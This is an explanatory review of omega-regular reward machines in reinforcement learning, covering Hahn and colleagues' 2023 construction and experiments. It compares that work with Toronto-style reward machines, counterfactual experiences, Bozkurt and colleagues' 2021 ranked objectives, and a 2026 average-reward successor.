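Hahn and colleagues implemented the construction in Mungojerrie, their open-source program for testing ways to turn requirements on endless behaviour into rewards. The program combines learning algorithms with a model checker, which computes exact probabilities when it has the full model (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023, *Mungojerrie*). The online documentation, *Mungojerrie*, lists reward schemes from eight papers, but not the omega-regular reward machine.

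The agent learned by tabular Q-learning, which stores one number Q(x, a) for every state x and action a. After a step from x to x′ with reward r, it moves Q(x, a) a small fraction α of the way towards

r + γ max Q(x′, b),

where the maximum runs over the actions b available in x′. Here γ is the learning algorithm's own discount factor, which is separate from λ. The authors set λ = 0.99 in all nine case studies, and γ = 0.999.

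| Task | Product states | Learning time (s) | f | ζ | Episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheapest | 6 | 0.56 | 10 | 0.99 | 3,000 |
| promises | 16 | 0.71 | 10 | 0.99 | 3,000 |
| robot 4x4 | 64 | 0.30 | 10 | 0.99 | 1,000 |
| virus | 859 | 61.28 | 10 | 0.95 | 150,000 |
| busyRing2 | 169 | 45.38 | 10 | 0.99 | 175,000 |
| twoWECs | 6 | 4.80 | 500 | 0.99 | 30,000 |
| officeZapPatrol | 876 | 165.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 350,000 |
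| officePreferences | 1,248 | 77.27 | 100 | 0 | 200,000 |
| officeZapPreferences | 1,254 | 111.01 | 100 | 0 | 250,000 |

Each small task isolates one use of the rewards. In "cheapest" they steer the agent to the lowest-cost path instead of the shortest. In "promises" they stand for advances that the agent receives in return for taking on an obligation, which the Büchi condition then enforces. In "busyRing2" they measure how much time a resource-sharing protocol spends on negotiation, and in "twoWECs" they make the agent prefer one of two sets of states that both satisfy the condition. The tasks "robot 4x4" and "virus" come from earlier work by the same authors on ranking several omega-regular conditions.

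The three office tasks are the patrol with the dangling wire, the delivery of mail and coffee, and a "Zap" version of the delivery task. A good strategy in these tasks takes many correct steps in a row, which random exploration seldom finds. Hahn and colleagues therefore set the initial stored values high, at 7 for the patrol and 100 for the deliveries, so that the agent favours untried actions until it has tested them. The program restarted an episode when the agent had spent too many steps in copy 1 without an accepting transition. The default limit was 20 steps, but it was raised to 100 for the patrol and 1,500 for the "Zap" deliveries.

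*Omega-Regular Reward Machines* reports that the values of the learned strategies matched those from the linear programs. In the patrol, the robot learned to take the long way round and leave the wire alone. This is good evidence that the construction works on these tasks with these settings. However, the comparison needs the full model, so a user who has only the real environment cannot repeat it.

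The settings vary by task in a way that fits the calculation above. One of the two smallest tasks has the largest f, 500, so problem size is a poor guide to choosing f. The default of 10 is well above the roughly 2 that the patrol needs with the illustrative route lengths.

The paper does not explain why ζ was lowered to 0.5 for the patrol, but the algorithm's discount factor may be the reason. Theorem 2 concerns an undiscounted total, whereas the algorithm uses γ = 0.999, which makes a reward of f worth less the later it comes. At ζ = 0.99 the robot completes 100 rounds on average before receiving this reward. With rounds of 42 steps on the safe route and 30 after a repair, the safe plan in copy 1 would be worth 0.189f and the risky plan 0.198f, so the robot would repair the wire however large f was. At ζ = 0.5 the values are 0.92f and 0.75f, so the robot would choose the safe plan if f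 were large enough. The theory requires a ζ close to 1 in general, but a learner that discounts may need a lower one.

The two delivery tasks use ζ = 0, which the paper's definition does not allow. With this setting, the first accepting transition in copy 1 always ends the run and gives a reward of f, so the agent has no incentive to make sure a second can follow. This is harmless if the robot can always make another delivery after each one. If a delivery could leave the robot stuck, strategies that deliver once and strategies that deliver forever would receive the same f.

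The paper reports no results for other methods on the same tasks. An ordinary reward machine with a hand-tuned penalty for breakdowns would have been a natural comparison in the patrol task, and could have shown whether f is any easier to set than the penalty. The paper also gives only one learning time per task, with no spread over repeated runs, so readers cannot tell how often training fails or how sensitive it is to the settings. It uses no neural networks, and its largest task has 1,254 product states, or 2,509 after the translation, few enough for a table to store a separate value for every action in every state.

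## How it relates to earlier and later reward machines

Hahn and colleagues conclude that omega-regular reward machines strictly generalise both reward machines and omega-regular conditions. Part of this is easy to check. If the designer marks every transition as accepting, every endless run meets the condition, so only discounted reward ranks the strategies. If the designer instead sets every reward to zero, only the Büchi condition matters.

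"Strictly" means that the new machine can also express rankings that neither of the older devices can, as the example with the letters a and b proves. In a finite environment, a best strategy always exists when the goal is either discounted reward from a reward machine or a Büchi condition. The combined goal in that example has no best strategy, so neither device alone can produce the same ranking.

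The fit is exact only for simple reward machines, which output numbers. In general reward machines, each machine state outputs a reward function, so the reward can depend on the exact environment state and action. Toro Icarte and colleagues need this for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, because the reward at every step includes a penalty proportional to the square of the forces the robot applies. An omega-regular reward machine receives only the propositions that hold in the current state, and these do not include the forces.

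In a finite environment, the designer can work around this by including the last action in the environment state, giving every state its own proposition, and having the machine store the previous state. Each reward then arrives one step late, which multiplies every total by λ and leaves the ranking unchanged. HalfCheetah's forces are real numbers, though, so a finite alphabet cannot have a separate symbol for each one. The claim therefore holds for finite environments, the only kind the 2023 paper considers.

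### Endless tasks and discounting

A reward machine without terminal states can run for ever, so Hahn and colleagues misdescribe the device when they also argue that reward machines take a finite-horizon view of the environment. One of the HalfCheetah tasks uses a machine without terminal states. The robot runs back and forth between two points and receives a reward of 1,000 for each lap, although the experiment stopped each run after 1,000 steps.

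The short horizon comes from discounting. With λ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, all rewards after the first 1,000 steps add at most 0.004 to the discounted total. The Toronto group trained its agents on discounted reward but reported average reward per step, because discounted scores depend heavily on the discount factor. In their example, an agent takes 104 steps to finish a task that can be done in 100. Its discounted score is 66 percent of the optimum at a discount factor of 0.9 and 41 percent at 0.8. Its average reward per step is 96 percent of the optimum regardless of the discount factor.

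Replacing discounted reward with average reward keeps the patrol robot away from the wire only if the rewards themselves also change. Otherwise, the risky plan still yields about 12 percent more reward, as it does with a λ very close to 1.

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* that a plain reward function, which depends only on the current step, cannot capture every omega-regular goal, even with average reward. In their example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. It can wait where it is or drive to the station and back. Every successful run ends with the car waiting for ever, so its average reward is the reward for one step of waiting. A car that waits for ever without visiting the station gets the same average. A reward machine with three states, for no visits, one visit and more than one, solves the problem by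 giving a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

Their main theorem extends this to every omega-regular goal. The reward machine tracks the automaton's state and records every transition the agent has seen. From these it computes patterns of behaviour, with one fixed action in each state, that the agent could repeat for ever to meet the condition. It gives a reward of 1 per step while the agent follows such a pattern. If the agent departs from the pattern, the rewards stop until it discovers a new transition.

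Each run's average reward approaches either 1 or 0, so the expected long-run average is the probability that the agent settles into a successful pattern. In the patrol, the safe route would score 1 and the risky plan 0.8, however long the rounds are. No parameter like f or ζ has to match the environment.

The construction needs a separate machine state for every set of transitions the agent might have seen, and 30 possible transitions give more than a billion sets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, even without knowing their probabilities, a machine about as large as the automaton is enough. The machine also has to read the environment's states and actions, because Alur and colleagues had proved that reading only labels is not enough. In the Toronto terminology, this requires a general reward machine rather than a simple one.

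Le and colleagues also give a learning algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors ever closer to 1. The algorithm eventually settles on optimal strategies, but nobody can say in advance when it will do so. Their translation covers only the probability of meeting the condition, so it can't include a second goal, such as delivering the mail before the coffee.

### Showing the agent its rewards

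Hahn and colleagues built their machines to express goals that discounted reward handles badly. The Toronto group built theirs to help agents learn faster, and its main method for this is *counterfactual experiences for reward machines* (CRM).

Suppose the robot on the office map steps into the office without coffee. Ordinary Q-learning on the product updates only the value of this step in machine state u₀, where it earns nothing. CRM also updates the step's value in u₁, where the robot has coffee and the same step would have completed the task and earned 1. After every real step, CRM makes such an update for every machine state. The extra experiences used in these updates are valid because the environment's transition probabilities don't depend on the machine's state, and the agent has access to the machine's rules. With tabular Q-learning, CRM still converges to an optimal strategy.

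CRM learned faster than plain learning on the product in all of the Toronto group's experiments. In the HalfCheetah lap task, the robot completed nine laps on average by the end of training. The same deep learning algorithm without CRM was no better than random after 30 million steps. CRM's extra updates increase computing time, from 2.5 seconds to about 12 for a single office task.

Toro Icarte and colleagues also use *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards that guide the agent without changing which strategies are best. They compute a value v(u) for each machine state by treating the machine as a small MDP in which the agent can choose the events. A move from u to u′ then earns an extra

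v(u) − γv(u′),

where γ is the discount factor. For the coffee task with γ = 0.9, v is 0.9 before the robot has coffee and 1 afterwards. A step that leaves the machine where it is therefore earns 0.09 before the coffee and 0.1 after it. Shaping helped on the grids but not in the continuous environments.

The 2023 experiments used plain Q-learning on the product rather than either method. CRM should work there too, at least when the machine is deterministic. The patrol machine has five states and the learning construction has two copies of each, so every step in the office could update ten values instead of one. That might have reduced the number of training episodes for the patrol from 350,000, but Hahn and colleagues do not test it.

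Camacho, Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed in 2019 to translate other formal languages into reward machines, so that one set of fast learning methods would work for all of them. Omega-regular reward machines could be another source language. Kazemi and colleagues define *probabilistic* reward machines, whose state can also change at random, and the two-copy construction of 2023 is close to one. But a translator given only the specification cannot set f and ζ.

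Neither group claims to have solved the problem of badly designed rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues write that a designer may forget to penalise a harmful side effect, and that reward machines in general do not address this. Hahn and colleagues accept that nobody can rule out every unintended behaviour in advance. Their accepting mark protects the patrol robot because the designer thought to require endless patrols, but it would not stop the robot from knocking over the decorations if the robot could do so while patrolling for ever.

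### The claim to be first

Hahn and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, no earlier work combined general omega-regular objectives with discounted rewards in model-free learning, which does not estimate the environment's transition probabilities. They cite a 2021 paper by Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic but describe it as combining "safety and discounted objectives". Kazemi and colleagues repeat this description in 2026.

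The description leaves out the second of the three goals that Bozkurt, Wang and Pajic (2021) rank in *Model-Free Learning of Safe yet Effective Controllers*. The agent must first maximise the probability of meeting a safety requirement, then the probability of meeting an arbitrary LTL formula, and then discounted reward. If the safety requirement is trivial, the ranking reduces to an LTL condition followed by discounted reward. They also observed, two years before the ECAI paper, that a best strategy may not exist, and used almost the same two-state example to show it.

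Their algorithm keeps a separate table of Q-values for each goal. In every state it discards the actions whose safety value is more than a small tolerance below the best, then does the same with the LTL values. From the remaining actions, it usually picks the one with the highest discounted reward, but with a small probability v it picks one at random. The random choices ensure that the agent keeps returning to accepting states when it can.

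Bozkurt and colleagues prove that, for any ν > 0, the algorithm converges to a strategy that is optimal for safety, optimal for the LTL formula among the safest strategies, and within ν of the best discounted reward among strategies that meet both conditions. The theorem requires v, the two tolerances and the artificial rewards for safety and LTL to be small enough. Like the 2023 theorems, it gives no way to find suitable values in an unknown environment.

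The claim to be first therefore holds only in a narrow sense. Omega-regular conditions include some that LTL cannot express, but the 2021 algorithm works on a Büchi automaton built from the formula, and its proofs do not seem to need the formula itself. The 2023 machine makes a clearer advance by putting numerical rewards on the automaton's transitions, so they can depend on history rather than only on the environment state, as in the 2021 paper. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin had combined the two kinds of goal in 2018, but with average instead of discounted reward and a method that estimates a model.

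The three-level ranking can also put safety ahead of reaching a goal, which a single Büchi condition cannot. In Bozkurt and colleagues' case study, a robot on a grid has two routes to its goal region. One always gets it there but breaks the safety rule with probability 0.2, while the other never breaks the rule but leaves the robot stuck with probability 0.36. If the designer merges both requirements into one condition, the robot takes the unsafe route, because it satisfies the condition with probability 0.8, compared with 0.64 for the safe route. If safety is ranked first, the robot takes the safe route.

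### Average reward as the second goal

A successor to the 2023 paper appeared in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in March 2026. It keeps the omega-regular condition as the first goal but makes long-run average reward the second. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, three of the 2023 paper's six authors, wrote it with Kazemi, Soudjani and Velasquez.

This changes whether a best strategy exists. Suppose the agent can stay in a state without the label a and earn 1 per step, or move to a state labelled a, where it earns nothing. The condition is that a occurs infinitely often. If the agent collects k rewards, visits a and returns, each cycle takes k + 2 steps and the average is

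k/(k + 2).

This is 0.8 for k = 8 and 0.99 for k = 198. If the agent increases k on every cycle, a still occurs infinitely often and the average approaches 1, the most that any strategy could earn. Every visit to a permanently lowers a discounted total, but infinitely many visits do not lower a long-run average if they become rare enough. The agent needs infinite memory to track a k that keeps growing. Any finite-memory strategy that meets the condition visits a with some fixed frequency, so its average stays below 1.

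The learning construction again has two phases, but the agent now alternates between them forever. In the first, it collects the ordinary rewards. On each step, with probability β, it switches to searching for an accepting transition, and until it finds one, every step gives a lower reward than any ordinary step would. It then returns to the first phase. The agent can also reset the automaton or cancel the search, but it receives a large penalty each time.

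For any ε > 0, if β is small enough and the penalty is large enough for that β, the best strategy in this construction meets the condition with the highest possible probability and earns within ε of the best average. To reach the best average exactly, Kazemi and colleagues let β shrink towards zero while the agent follows the learned strategy. Their theorem allows any sequence that tends to zero, but some shrink too fast. If β is 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on over successive steps, the expected number of searches is at most one. In the example above, the agent would then almost surely stop visiting a and fail the condition. A slower sequence such as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 avoids this, because its sum is infinite and the searches never stop.

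The method has two main restrictions:

- The condition must be an *absolute liveness* property, which means that adding any finite beginning to an accepted sequence gives another accepted sequence. "Infinitely often a" qualifies, but "never enter the trap" does not.
- The environment must be *communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other.

Together they make it safe for the agent to learn in a single run without restarts, since no mistake is permanent. They also mean that the best satisfaction probability is always 0 or 1. The successor cannot handle the patrol with the dangling wire, the example that motivated the 2023 machine, because a disabled robot can never return to its rounds. Kazemi and colleagues extend the method to environments with some states that the agent is bound to leave for good, but this still excludes a robot that can either patrol for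 ever or break down for ever.

Kazemi and colleagues tested the two-goal method on seven small cases, with 2 to 28 environment states and 8 to 896 product states. Learning took less than two seconds in each. All the learned strategies met their conditions with probability 1, and the average rewards were close to optimal. The largest gap was in "vessels", where the average reward was −0.1 and the optimum was 0.

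The two-state example above scored 0.999 out of 1. The paper's default of β = 0.05 would interrupt the agent about every 20 steps and limit its average to roughly 20/22, or 0.91, so the example presumably used a smaller β. The paper compares its single-goal method with earlier ones but gives no such comparison for two goals.

### Promises about the future and other extensions

*Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023), which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2024, lets rewards depend on promises about the future. An ordinary reward machine gives rewards for what has already happened, but here the agent can collect a reward now by committing to something like visiting a certain room infinitely often. The "promises" task in the 2023 experiments is a small version of this idea. The paper also uses reward machines that offer a choice of next state, which can represent the decision to make a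 promise.

Other reward machines of 2025 and 2026 extend what a machine can recognise. Toro Icarte and colleagues had suggested going beyond finite memory, and *pushdown* reward machines do so by adding a stack, which lets them check, for example, that a robot has made as many deliveries as pickups. *Symbolic* reward machines test observed values directly instead of using a fixed list of propositions. Machines based on *signal temporal logic* handle requirements on measured quantities over time, such as keeping a speed below a limit for ten seconds. None of these additions by itself handles endless behaviour, because a designer would still need an acceptance condition to specify what must happen infinitely often. Of the reward machines from these two years, those of Kazemi and colleagues address endless behaviour directly.
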